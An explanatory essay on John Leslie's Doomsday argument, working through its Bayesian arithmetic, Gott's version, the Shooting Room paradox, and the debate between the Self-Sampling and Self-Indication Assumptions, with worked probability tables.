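# John Leslie's Doomsday argument: raising the estimated risk of human extinction

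## What does Leslie's Doomsday argument say, and why does it compare people to numbered balls?

The Doomsday argument uses probability theory to reason about how many humans will ever live. It starts from the number who have lived so far, which estimates put between 60 and 120 billion. People alive today are among the very first humans if humanity lasts for millions of years or spreads through the galaxy, but they occupy a fairly ordinary place in its history if it dies out within a few centuries. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada and the argument's best-known defender, treats this difference as evidence that the risk of early extinction is higher than a study of the dangers alone would suggest.

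The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first, in the early 1980s, but did not publish it. Leslie heard rumours of the idea from the physicist Frank Tipler, according to Nick Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), and worked it out in print himself. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* (2002), a guide to the scientific literature on the far future, lists Leslie's May 1989 article in the Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society as the first published exposition. He followed it with several journal papers and then the book *The End of the World* (1996), which is the fullest statement. Carter stood by the reasoning in a 2004 talk, *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, in which he credited Leslie with developing the thesis and called its conclusion "rather obvious".

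Leslie's Doomsday argument concludes that we should raise our best estimate of the risk of human extinction, whatever that estimate is, as Mark Greenberg explained in *Apocalypse not just now* (1999), his review of Leslie's book in the London Review of Books. The argument does not predict a date. In his newspaper article *The end is nigh* (1996), Leslie first makes a rough estimate of the risk from nuclear war, engineered disease, loss of the ozone layer, runaway warming and computers that might replace people. He then applies the argument, which raised his own figure for the next five centuries from about 5 per cent to 40 per cent.

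### The urn

Some vocabulary is needed to see how large the revision should be. The prior is the probability you give a hypothesis before you count a particular piece of evidence; here it is the extinction risk estimated from hazards alone. The posterior is the probability you give the same hypothesis once you have counted the evidence. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on its rival. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, connects them most simply if you write probabilities as odds, so that 5 per cent becomes 5 to 95, or 1 to 19:

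posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Greenberg's example is an urn that holds either 10 balls or 100, numbered in order from 1. You draw a ball at random and it is ball 3. If the urn holds 10 balls, the chance of drawing that ball was 1 in 10. If it holds 100, the chance was 1 in 100. The Bayes factor is therefore 10 in favour of the small urn. What you should end up believing depends on the prior as well:

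| Prior for the 10-ball urn | Prior odds | Odds after ball 3 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 10 to 19 | about 34% |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 10 to 999 | about 1% |

The draw only multiplies the odds by ten in every row, so someone who began almost certain that the urn was large is still almost certain afterwards.

Ball 3 is evidence for the small urn because it is ten times as likely to be drawn from that urn as from the large one. The same is true of any ball from 1 to 10, while a ball from 11 to 100 would have proved that the urn was large. Leslie tends to describe ball 3 as exceptionally early in a large urn, which invites the reply that every ball is improbable in a large urn. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, grants this but answers that only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. Greenberg gives an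 example that doesn't depend on earliness. Your name comes out 20th from an urn that holds either 20 names or 40. Twentieth is in the middle of 40, yet the draw still doubles the odds that the urn holds 20.

Greenberg also shows that small changes to the setup break the inference. Suppose that balls 11 to 100 are heavier and sink to the bottom, out of reach. Then the chance of drawing ball 3 is 1 in 10 for either urn, so the Bayes factor is 1 and you learn nothing about which urn you have. Or suppose that the small urn holds ten balls bearing any ten of the numbers from 1 to 100. Then the chance of drawing ball 3 is 1 in 100 for either urn, and you again learn nothing. The inference works only if you could have drawn any ball in the urn and ball 3 is certain to be in it on both hypotheses.

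### From balls to people

In applying this reasoning to humanity, the number of balls in the urn corresponds to the total number of humans who will ever live. Bostrom's example uses two possible totals. The total is 200 billion on Doom Soon, the hypothesis that humanity ends before many more people are born, and 200 trillion on Doom Delayed, the hypothesis that humanity survives long enough to become far more numerous. The number on the ball corresponds to your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, which Bostrom puts at about 60 billion. The prior, which for an urn might come from a coin toss, comes from ordinary estimates of the extinction risk from war, disease and other threats.

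If you could equally well have had any rank, the chance of having exactly yours is 1 in 200 billion on Doom Soon and 1 in 200 trillion on Doom Delayed, which gives a Bayes factor of 1,000 in favor of Doom Soon. Your exact rank hardly matters, just as it made no difference whether you drew ball 3 or ball 7. More recent counts put births so far at 117 billion, but the factor stays the same because that is still below 200 billion. The calculation measures only births. Carter noted that a slow, perhaps prolonged, decline in population would fit the reasoning just as well as a sudden catastrophe.

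Someone draws a ball from the urn, but nobody drew you from the pool of all humans, and Greenberg thinks this alone defeats the analogy. In place of a real draw, the argument uses a premise that Bostrom named the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* states it as a rule that one should reason as if one had been picked at random from all observers. More exactly, the pool is one's reference class, the observers from which one treats oneself as a random draw. Leslie never formulated the rule this way. He wrote that one should, without evidence to the contrary, think of one's position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". But the two probabilities in the previous paragraph depend on the SSA, and everything else in the calculation is either an estimate of hazards or Bayes' theorem. Leslie conceded in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010) that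 how to apply his principle is controversial.

Leslie defends this reasoning in his 1996 book with a story about emeralds, which Bostrom's chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* quotes and examines. In one century, three people each receive an emerald. Several centuries later, five thousand other people each receive one. You know the plan and have an emerald, but you do not know which century you are in. Leslie thinks you should bet on the later one, because if every recipient does so, five thousand win and three lose. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, your probability of being in the later century should be 5,000 out of 5,003, or about 99.9 per cent.

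Counting winners is not quite a proof. Bostrom points out, about a similar case, that a rule giving each person by name the correct bet would produce even more winners, though nobody has the information needed to identify that rule. He adds that the participants all have the same evidence and so should all hold the same probability. If that probability differs from the actual proportion, a bookmaker can offer bets on which the group as a whole is sure to lose money. With this addition, the emerald case does seem to show that you can sensibly treat yourself as a random member of a group even though nobody ran a lottery and the members live centuries apart.

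But 5,003 people receive emeralds whichever century is yours, so you know the size of the group and are unsure only of your place in it. The Doomsday argument concerns the unknown size of a group in which you already know your place. Somebody can accept Leslie's bet on the emeralds without drawing any conclusion about the number of future humans, because the story never compares a world with few people to one with many.

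Bostrom's primer gives a case that matches the human situation much more closely. A fair coin decides whether one person comes into existence in each of a hundred numbered cubicles or only in the first ten. You wake up in one of them, open the door and find the number 7. By the SSA, the probability that there are only ten people rises from 50 per cent to 91, as in the first row of the table. The result assumes that you put the probability at 50 per cent before you opened the door, and some critics reply that your existence was already evidence for the outcome with a hundred people.

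Another difficulty is that everyone already knows roughly when they live. Bostrom's 1996 essay addresses this with a thought experiment from Leslie's book, in which you are in an isolation chamber and have no idea of your birth rank. If you then learned that your rank was above 200 billion, you would know that Doom Soon was false. When one result would disprove a hypothesis, the opposite result must support it at least a little. So learning that your rank is about 60 billion must raise the probability of Doom Soon, and the same conclusion should hold even if you knew your rank all along.

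By 2002 Bostrom thought the chamber argument had a gap. It works only if we can describe a state of mind in which you have all your actual evidence about the hazards, don't know your birth rank, and have good reason to treat every rank as equally likely. He could not find a description that a sceptic would have to accept, and he called the matter a "loose end". He seems to be right, because the chamber shows only what follows if you were ever willing to give some probability to having each rank, including those of people not yet born, and a sceptic can decline to do so.

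### Gott's version and the forecast of 17,000 years

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently arrived at a related argument that uses no estimates of hazards, and published it in Nature as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott 1993). He assumes that nothing is special about the moment at which you observe something, so the moment falls at random within the thing's lifetime. There is then a 95 per cent chance that you are in the middle 95 per cent of that lifetime. At the edges of this range, either 1/40 or 39/40 of the lifetime has passed, so the future should last between 1/39 of the past and 39 times the past. In *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2003) calculates that a species 200,000 years old should therefore last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. He calls Gott's argument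 "Gott's Line" and Leslie's "Leslie's Wedge", and observes that each depends on an assumption about sampling that should be tested empirically.

Gott's rule has had some success. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. The 50 per cent version of the rule gave it an even chance of lasting between 2.67 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. In *Space Longevity* he reported a success rate of 94.55 per cent for the 95 per cent version across 313 world leaders in power in May 1993.

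Bostrom objects that Gott's rule ignores the prior probability. Suppose you belong to a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight, and the explosives are already in the truck. Gott's rule still gives Stonehenge an excellent chance of surviving the year because it is thousands of years old, even though you have good reason to expect otherwise. Gott could restrict the rule to cases where we have no other relevant information, but then it would not apply to humanity, because we know a good deal about our prospects.

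The physicist Carlton Caves independently made the same criticism in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). His 2008 paper of the same title helps explain the rule's track record. If you observe a large mixed collection of things at random moments, it is trivially true that 95 per cent will be in the middle 95 per cent of their lifetimes. This holds for the collection as a whole, before you look at any particular age. Once you know how old a particular thing is, the prediction depends on your prior for things of that kind. The rule could therefore do well over 313 leaders and still be a poor guide to one in the last month of a final term.

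The result also depends heavily on whether one counts years or births. Gott's range of 5,100 to 7.8 million years comes from counting years. Bostrom applied the same rule to births, with 60 billion so far, and got between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion still to come. If the population settles at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, Bostrom's upper limit amounts to less than 16,000 years.

A calculation of this second kind reached the newspapers in June 2026. Manon Bischoff set it out in Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* (2026). There is a 95 per cent probability that you are not among the first 5 per cent of all humans, in which case the total is at most 20 times the 117 billion born so far, or 2.34 trillion. Subtracting those already born and dividing by 130 million births a year gives 17,100 years. The arithmetic is correct, but the headline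 makes an upper limit look like an expected date. The same method gives an even chance that the last birth comes within 900 years. Jack Murtagh, in Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* (2026), used it to get a 50 per cent range of 295 to 2,659 years. Four days after Bischoff's article, The News International's *When will humans go extinct?* (2026) reported a "new study" and a "breakthrough", though Gott had published the birth-rank form of his rule in 1994.

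Bischoff compares two boxes of ping-pong balls, which is Leslie's kind of reasoning, but the figure of 17,100 years does not come from that comparison or from any estimate of war or disease. The calculation still uses a prior. Yann Benétreau-Dupin's *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) sets out the birth-rank version with Gott's prior, in which the probability of a total of N humans is proportional to 1/N. The chance of any particular rank, given N, is also 1/N. Multiplying the two gives a posterior proportional to 1/N² for every total at least as large as your rank. The probability that the total exceeds 20 times your rank is then 1 in 20, which is the remaining 5 per cent in the forecast.

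That prior treats a total between 200 billion and 2 trillion people as just as likely as one between 2 trillion and 20 trillion, whatever the state of the world's nuclear arsenals. Leslie instead started from his estimate of the hazards. In his version, two people who disagree about the danger of nuclear war should still disagree about the risk of extinction after accounting for their birth rank, whereas the version in the newspapers gives them both the same figure of 17,100 years.

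## How does the argument turn a small estimated risk into a large one?

Leslie started with a 5 per cent risk of extinction within five centuries, a "guesstimate" based on a survey of hazards. Nuclear weapons had outlasted the Soviet Union and were spreading to poor countries. Gene splicing could produce new diseases for use as weapons, and the attacker's own vaccines might fail. A thinner ozone layer might kill the ocean's phytoplankton, and warming might release enough methane to cause further warming. Leslie also mentioned much stranger dangers, such as a physics experiment energetic enough to knock a field that fills all of space into a lower state, starting a bubble that destroys the galaxy.

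The survey includes computers because they helped to control nuclear weapons and ran information systems whose breakdown might be catastrophic. People working on artificial intelligence also often expected computers to overtake humans during the 21st century. Several suggested that it might then be good for computers to replace everyone, since they could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter. Leslie thought it far from clear that computers, however smart, would ever be conscious or have lives worth living. He worried that people who believed otherwise might act on that belief, and reported that at least one expert was already working towards replacing humans.

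Ronald Bracewell, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, set out the book's longer list of risks in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). Not counting some risks that Leslie blamed on religion and philosophy, the list has 23 entries, including volcanoes, unwillingness to rear children, annihilation by extraterrestrials and, twice, "something-we-know-not-what".

Bracewell complained that Leslie never combined these risks mathematically. Leslie's stated reason was that the total "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". But actuaries combine causes of death all the time. If the hazards are independent, multiplying the chances of surviving each one gives the chance of surviving them all, so the total risk can never exceed 100 per cent. This would have been a useful check. For example, if all 23 hazards were equally dangerous, a total risk of 5 per cent would give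 each about a 1 in 450 chance of killing everybody within five centuries. Bracewell's method needs a probability for every hazard and some idea of how they interact, since a computer fault might start a nuclear war. Those numbers would also have been guesses, but readers could have seen which ones most affected the total.

Leslie published two different figures for the risk after counting birth rank. The 40 per cent appeared in his newspaper article of February 1996. In his book, published the following month, he put the chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of 30 per cent. The philosopher Quentin Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, cited a private communication from Leslie that 5 per cent is the figure before the Doomsday argument and 30 per cent the figure after it. Bracewell seems to have mistaken the 30 per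 cent for Leslie's estimate from the hazards alone. Anyone who took 30 per cent as the prior and applied the same shift again would arrive at 78 per cent.

Smith's notes also show how quickly a survey of this kind can become outdated. Leslie replied to one of Smith's criticisms by citing 1996 press reports of extreme forecasts, which did not come true, that 45,000 mainframe computers would crash in a "millennium meltdown" and paralyse whole societies.

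### Why the simple calculation gives 98 per cent

You can work out from Leslie's figures how strong he took the evidence of birth rank to be. Raising the estimated risk from 5 per cent to 30 per cent takes a Bayes factor of about 8, and raising it to 40 per cent takes a factor of about 13.

These factors are much smaller than the ones Leslie's own article implies. According to the article, about one in ten of all humans who will ever live are alive today if humanity dies out soon. The proportion might be one in 10,000 if humanity survives for many more centuries at its present size, and less than one in ten million if it colonises the galaxy. Dividing the first proportion by the others gives a Bayes factor in favour of early extinction of 1,000 against longer survival and more than a million against colonising the galaxy. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* applies a factor of 1,000,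 from totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, to a prior of 5 per cent. The odds of Doom Soon rise from 1:19 to 1,000:19, which is a probability of 98 per cent.

So the question is less how 5 per cent could become 30 than why it didn't become 98. Part of the answer could be that two hypotheses are too few. Bostrom says as much about his own example, and adds that his own prior covers a wide range of totals. Suppose that you keep 5 per cent on 200 billion but divide the rest between 2 trillion and 200 trillion:

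| Total number of humans | Prior | Chance of your birth rank, relative to the first row | Prior × relative chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 5% | 1 | 5% | 52% |
| 2 trillion | 45% | 1/10 | 4.5% | 47% |
| 200 trillion | 50% | 1/1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The hazard estimate is still 5 per cent, but the posterior probability of Doom Soon has fallen from 98 per cent to 52. Almost all of the difference comes from the middle row, the future with 2 trillion people. Your birth rank is only ten times less likely in that future than under Doom Soon, so that future keeps much of its probability, while the future with 200 trillion loses nearly all of its share. The result depends heavily on how much probability you give to futures of moderate size, and a survey of hazards over the next five centuries provides very little evidence about that.

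The result also depends on how many people are born in each century. At the recent rate of about 130 million births a year, five more centuries would bring the total number of people ever born to roughly 180 billion, so 200 billion is a reasonable figure for Leslie's Doom Soon. Leslie also assumes that births will stay near or above their present level for most of the rest of human history, which Mark Greenberg calls dubious in his review in the London Review of Books. If births fell so far that the total reached only 400 billion even in a long human history, the Bayes factor would be 2, and an estimated risk of 5 per cent would rise to less than 10 per cent.

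The simple calculation would give Leslie's own figure of 30 per cent if the only alternative to Doom Soon were a total of about 1.6 trillion people. Reaching that total would take nearly 12,000 more years at the recent birth rate, a very modest future compared with the galactic colonies Leslie had in mind. He did not defend the figure this way, however. According to Smith, Leslie said it was no higher because the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent.

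### Indeterminism and the Shooting Room

In an indeterministic world, the present does not determine everything that will happen later. Leslie thought this spoils the comparison with an urn. An urn already holds a definite number of balls, even if nobody knows it, but there may not yet be any fact about how many humans there will be.

Leslie's Shooting Room story shows why this might matter. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999) give the rules in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*. One person enters a room and an executioner throws two fair dice. On a double six, he shoots everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise the person leaves unharmed and nine new people come in for the next throw, then 90, then 900, and so on. If the double six comes in the third round, 100 people have entered the room and 90 of them die. The proportion who die is also 90 per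 cent if the game ends in any later round, and the probability that it eventually ends is 1.

Suppose you are in the room and the executioner is about to throw. If you think of yourself as a typical player, your chance of dying seems to be 90 per cent. But you will die only if two fair dice land double six, which has a chance of 1 in 36, or about 3 per cent. The typical player's reasoning seems to give the wrong answer here, and it is much like the Doomsday argument. The human population has also grown very fast, so if humanity ended soon, an unusually large share of all humans would have lived near the end.

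Bartha and Hitchcock make the puzzle harder by adding the player's mother. The player, George, is in the room and puts his chance of dying at 1 in 36. His mother, Tracy, later hears that he was called and that the game is over, but not whether he survived. She reasons that 90 per cent of the players died, so George probably did. Yet both knew all along that the game would end, so it is hard to see what she has learned that he didn't know.

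Bartha and Hitchcock respond that Tracy's reasoning assumes George was equally likely to have any place in the queue. The game needs an unlimited supply of people, and no ordinary probability distribution can give the same probability to infinitely many places, because the total would be either zero or infinite. Some early places must therefore be more likely than later ones. Bartha and Hitchcock prove that, whatever the distribution, Tracy's answer is then 1 in 36 as well. This is because George dies in one case out of 36 in whichever round he is called, and adding up the rounds can't change that.

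They also show that Tracy can keep her answer of 90 per cent if she is allowed to use infinitely small probabilities. In that case, learning that George was called makes a very long game so much more likely that the probability of the game ever ending drops from 1 to 5/162. Multiplying 5/162 by 90 per cent gives 1/36, so George's answer is still correct before it is known that the game is over.

*Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* traces the paradox to the infinite expected number of players. Each round has about ten times as many people as the last and is only slightly less likely to take place. The paradox disappears when the expected number is finite. Suppose there are only a billion people, enough for ten rounds. There is then a 75 per cent chance that no double six comes up and everybody lives, so nobody can promise in advance that 90 per cent of the players will die. Since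 the number of humans is presumably limited too, the Shooting Room paradox probably has no counterpart in the human case. The principle that you should go by the dice when you know they are fair still applies.

But nobody knows the odds of human survival as George knows the odds of a double six. Leslie dealt with this in another story, which *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* quotes from his book. You are in a room with as many people as will have been born before 2150. God throws two dice and, unless they land double six, creates ninety thousand times as many people in a second room. If you know that the dice are indeterministic and perfectly fair, the chance of a double six is still 1 in 36 after you find yourself in the first room. If you have strong reason to suspect that the dice are loaded, Leslie thinks you should conclude that they probably landed double six. In the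 real world we can't be sure of the chances, so he held that indeterminism weakens the Doomsday argument without destroying it.

This accounts for a posterior between 5 and 98 per cent, but the reasoning gives no basis for choosing 30 rather than 20 or 60. Leslie kept the qualification in his later work. Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, offered the argument "in a weakened form" for a world that is probably indeterministic, and thought that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. Leslie (2008), in *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument*, went further and allowed that in such a world the argument may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion. Two years later Leslie concluded that the chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high", a much less specific claim than a percentage for extinction.

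Bostrom reported Leslie's view of indeterminism in 1996 but chose not to discuss it. He rejected it in a brief note in his 2002 chapter, without giving a reason there. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* gives one. Determinism means that everything follows from the initial conditions of the universe, but those conditions might have been a matter of chance. Imagine that God threw the fair dice before the universe began and built the result into it. There would then be a settled fact about how many humans will live, but you would know no more about it than if the dice were still in the air. This objection seems right. Leslie's two cases differ in whether you know that the dice are fair, and that difference can explain what he attributed to indeterminism.

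### When the chance of doom is itself uncertain

The same paper rebuilds the Doomsday argument around this point, in a form it attributes to Carter. In this version, birth rank is evidence about how likely a species like ours is to go extinct early, and it bears on our own prospects only through that likelihood.

For example, suppose you think a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads only a third of the time. You toss it once and get heads. Heads is one and a half times as likely if the coin is fair, so your probability that it is fair rises from 50 per cent to 60. Your probability of heads on the next toss rises only from about 42 per cent to 43, because it is still a weighted average of a half and a third.

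For humanity, let x be the chance that a species like ours ends after 200 billion people instead of 200 trillion. Picture a very large number of such species. Every one of them, long-lived or short-lived, has 200 billion people among its first 200 billion. The proportion of all people who have such an early rank is therefore

200 billion / (200 billion × x + 200 trillion × (1 − x)) = 1/(1000 − 999x)

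You multiply the prior probability of each value of x by this factor, then rescale so that the total is 1. The factor is 0.001 when x is 0, only about 0.002 when x is 50 per cent, 0.09 when x is 99 per cent, and 1 when early extinction is certain. So an early birth rank is little help in deciding between low and moderate chances of early extinction, but it strongly favours a chance close to 100 per cent.

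If you know x for certain, as in Leslie's fair-dice case, the factor does not change your probability of Doom Soon. For example, you might know that exactly half of all such species end early. Short-lived and long-lived species have the same number of people with early ranks, so half of the people with early ranks belong to species that end early. Your probability of Doom Soon therefore stays at 50 per cent.

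When x is uncertain, the result depends on how you spread your belief across its possible values. All the distributions below give Doom Soon a prior of 50 per cent. The middle four rows are the paper's examples, and the first and last rows are the two extremes.

| Belief about the chance of early doom | Posterior for Doom Soon |
|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 50% |
| Mostly near the middle | 66% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | 86% |
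| More weight towards both ends | 95% |
| Even more posterior weight on near-certain doom, from a U-shaped prior | 97% |
| Either 0 or 100%, with equal probability | 99.9% |

The last row is the ordinary urn calculation. It treats early extinction as either certain or impossible for species like ours, which is an extreme belief. The paper suggests that Carter would have put most of the weight near the ends, which would make the probability of long survival just a few per cent. Its evidence is a passage in which Carter discusses how long intelligent life takes to evolve, and the same attitude may not suit a question about war and disease. The paper offers the distributions only as common examples.

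The method matters even more with a prior as low as Leslie's. If the totals are still 200 billion and 200 trillion, and you are sure that the chance of early doom is between 0 and 10 per cent, with every value equally likely, your estimate rises from 5 per cent to 5.1 per cent. The posterior must stay within the range of chances you considered possible at the start.

Now suppose you allow a probability of 1 in 1,000 that early extinction is inevitable for any species like ours, and adjust your other beliefs so that the overall risk is still 5 per cent. If you put the rest of your belief on a single value of x, the posterior is 51 per cent. If you instead give the 1 in 1,000 probability to a 99 per cent chance of early extinction, the posterior is about 12 per cent. To get Leslie's figure of 30 per cent, you would have to give inevitable doom a probability of about 1 in 2,700, while 1 in 27,000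 would give about 8 per cent. It is hard to see how anyone could choose between those two probabilities by surveying nuclear weapons, diseases and computers.

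## Does the fact that you exist cancel the shift?

Mark Greenberg's objection to the urn analogy goes beyond the lack of a real draw. With the urn, any ball could have come out, and the one you drew was certain to be there on either hypothesis. In his London Review of Books article, Greenberg argues that people cannot meet both conditions at once.

Suppose you could have had any birth rank, as in a random draw. Under Doom Delayed, you are one of 200 trillion people, only one in a thousand of whom would have existed if humanity had stopped at 200 billion. So you can't assume that you would have existed under Doom Soon, and the second condition fails. It holds if the first 200 billion people are the same individuals under both hypotheses and a long future only adds other people after them. But then you would have been among the first 200 billion either way, so your early rank is equally likely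 under both hypotheses.

Leslie replied that you should take it as given that you were born human, and ask only how likely you were to live in the 20th century. When Greenberg pressed him in a public exchange, he added that a vast future population would make you exceptionally early even if you could not have been born later. Greenberg answered that this begs the question, because if you had no chance of any other position, calling your earliness unlikely just means calling a large future unlikely.

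Bostrom (2002), in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, has a better defence. The Self-Sampling Assumption only tells you what probability to give to having a given position if the world is a given way. It does not imply that you could have been a 16th-century human, because you can be unsure of your position without supposing that you might have been somebody else. This seems to answer half of Greenberg's dilemma. The other half is that if every rank was open to you, you were less likely to be born if humanity is small than if it is large. Leslie found it counterintuitive that more humans would give you a better chance of being born, but Greenberg pointed out that this follows from the randomness that Leslie's own argument needs.

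### Why the two effects cancel

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) turns this thought into a rule that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. The physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks first used something like it against the Doomsday argument in 1992, though not very explicitly. Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed in 1994 that it cancels the Doomsday shift exactly, and Bartha and Hitchcock independently found the same result. The cosmologist Ken Olum gave the fullest early defence in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), arguing that we should treat people who might have existed in the same way as people who do.

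The calculation needs only one more step than Leslie's. Start from his 5 per cent and Bostrom's two totals:

| Evidence counted so far | Odds of Doom Soon to Doom Delayed | Probability of Doom Soon |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards alone | 5 to 95 | 5% |
| Also your existence, which favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1 | 5 to 95,000 | about 0.005% |
| Also your birth rank, which favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1 | 5 to 95 | 5% |

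Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence multiplies the prior probability of a total of N people by N, and your exact birth rank multiplies it by 1/N. These factors cancel for any prior and any number of possible totals. You can rule out only the totals smaller than your birth rank. Somebody who accepts SIA should therefore leave their estimate of the extinction risk unchanged.

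Olum defends the middle row of the table with a laboratory version of the argument. An experimenter tosses a fair coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms on heads or a thousand on tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If the experimenter picked people at random from a huge pool of volunteers, the fact that you were picked favours tails by 100 to 1. Your low room number favours heads by the same amount, so the probability of heads is still 50 per cent. But if the experimenter had promised to include you however the coin landed, your presence would be no evidence either way, and your room number would raise the probability of heads to 99 per cent.

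Everyone agrees about both experiments but disagrees about which one resembles being born. Olum chooses the random one because all the people in it can reason the same way. In the other, at most ten people could have had the promise, so if the coin landed tails, at least 990 people in the rooms did not. To assume you had a similar promise of being born, you would have to think the world was bound to contain you in particular.

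Bostrom replies that you are a random member of the people who actually exist, since only people who exist can treat themselves as a sample. He grants that SIA would be right if a messenger had picked a possible person at random and reported whether that person existed, but you could never have learned that you did not exist.

That difference may matter less than it seems. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes a sailor who tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two, with women in different ports. If he has only one, the child will be born in whichever port a certain guidebook lists first. You are his child and have not seen the guidebook. Your birth was certain if he chose two children and had a chance of one half if he chose one, so the probability that you have a half-sibling is two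 thirds. Your mother, who would have existed whether or not you were born, would agree. If you then find that the guidebook lists your port first, your birth was certain either way, and the probability returns to one half. Your birth was therefore evidence that he had two children, even though you could never have observed that you had not been born, and learning your port's place in the list cancelled that evidence.

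### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA looks much less attractive when nobody knows their birth rank. Bostrom imagines physicists in the year 2100 who have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates they consider equally likely. On one theory the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run a simple experiment to test the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more probable. Birth rank can't undo this shift, since we don't know how many observers elsewhere in the universe came before us. If one theory made the universe infinite, SIA would make the philosopher certain of that theory without any observation.

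Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning, provided the theories really were equally likely beforehand. If both kinds of universe existed, everyone would agree that you were almost certainly in one of the large ones, and he thinks it should make no difference that only one kind exists. He also suggests we should perhaps have given the larger universe a lower prior. If a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if he promises ten million. So your trust must fall at least as fast as the promised payment rises. A theory might likewise become less credible in proportion to the size of the universe it describes.

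This second answer is weak. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, point out that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. Simplicity in science usually means few independent assumptions, and a simple theory can describe an enormous amount of matter. Bostrom and Ćirković also change the example so that both universes are the same size but one has a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars to win one thousand and loses. He gladly makes the same bet again, because the experiment's one in a million chance of being misleading is not nearly small enough to overcome odds of a trillion to one.

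Matthew Adelstein, defending SIA in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024), deals with part of this problem by noting that nobody should be certain of SIA itself. Suppose the philosopher has a 1 per cent doubt about SIA and would consider the theories equally likely if it were false. He should then give the less populated universe a probability of about 0.5 per cent, and an experiment that reliable would make it almost certain. So a sensible believer in SIA would not ignore experiments. But before the first one, he would still be about 99.5 per cent confident in the more populated universe, which many physicists would find presumptuous.

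### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal tries to get the same cancellation without SIA or the Self-Sampling Assumption. Under his method, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, your evidence is that somebody exists with all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, without the further claim that this person is you.

Your memories include the knowledge that about 60 billion people were born before you. The chance that the person with that birth rank would have your other memories is tiny, but it doesn't depend on how many people are born afterwards. Your evidence is therefore equally likely under Doom Soon and Doom Delayed, so the estimate stays at 5 per cent. This reasoning also doesn't require you to decide which other creatures count as observers.

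Neal's method does not avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem, because a universe with more observers gives more chances for somebody to have your memories. He defends this result when two theories differ in how densely observers fill the universe. His example is a theory by the astronomer Marochnik, on which Earth-like planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose a tenth of stars are in this region, and you begin with even odds between Marochnik's theory and one that puts such planets everywhere. Under SIA, the odds on Marochnik's theory fall to 1 to 10 because it gives fewer observers. You then find that the Sun is in the right region, which is ten times more likely on Marochnik's theory, so the odds return to even. Leslie thought it absurd that a successful prediction should leave a theory no more probable than it was at the start. Under the Self-Sampling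 Assumption alone, the odds would rise to 10 to 1 in favour of Marochnik's theory.

To test this, Neal imagines a few intelligent beings in the atmosphere of every star. They would exist under either theory, so their existence doesn't favour either one. For the beings in our Sun, finding people on a nearby planet favours the theory that planets are everywhere by 10 to 1, and learning that the Sun is in Marochnik's region brings the odds back to even. They then have the same astronomical evidence as we do, so it is hard to see why we should favour Marochnik's theory ten times more than they do.

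Neal admits that this does not refute the Self-Sampling Assumption. If the star-beings treat themselves as random members of a group that includes us, they too reach odds of 10 to 1. But they must first favour Marochnik's theory simply because it has fewer planet-dwellers, which is the Doomsday argument in another form. The example therefore gives SIA some support, though only for theories about universes of equal size. Neal thinks we can draw no clear conclusion when the sizes differ.

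### Other civilisations

The cancellation can also happen when all the observers are real rather than merely possible. Bostrom supposes you know that the universe contains a million civilisations with 200 billion members each over their whole history, and a million with 200 trillion each. You don't know which kind humanity is, but you estimate from the hazards that there is a 5 per cent chance it is small. By the Self-Sampling Assumption, you are a random member of all these civilisations, so you are a thousand times more likely to be human if humanity is large. This changes the odds of small to large from 5:95 to 5:95,000. Your early birth rank then returns them to 5:95, as in the table.

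Bostrom concludes that the Doomsday argument is valid only if it includes everyone in the reference class, which he calls the no-outsider requirement. Leslie rejected this requirement in his 1996 book, as he had to in order to keep the full shift in a universe whose other civilisations we knew well. Olum considers it very strange that our prospects could depend on aliens too far away ever to affect us. Bostrom answers that the aliens change only what we should believe, and that we routinely draw conclusions about distant places from nearby ones. That is a fair reply, but if the requirement holds, a good survey of the galaxy could cancel Leslie's shift.

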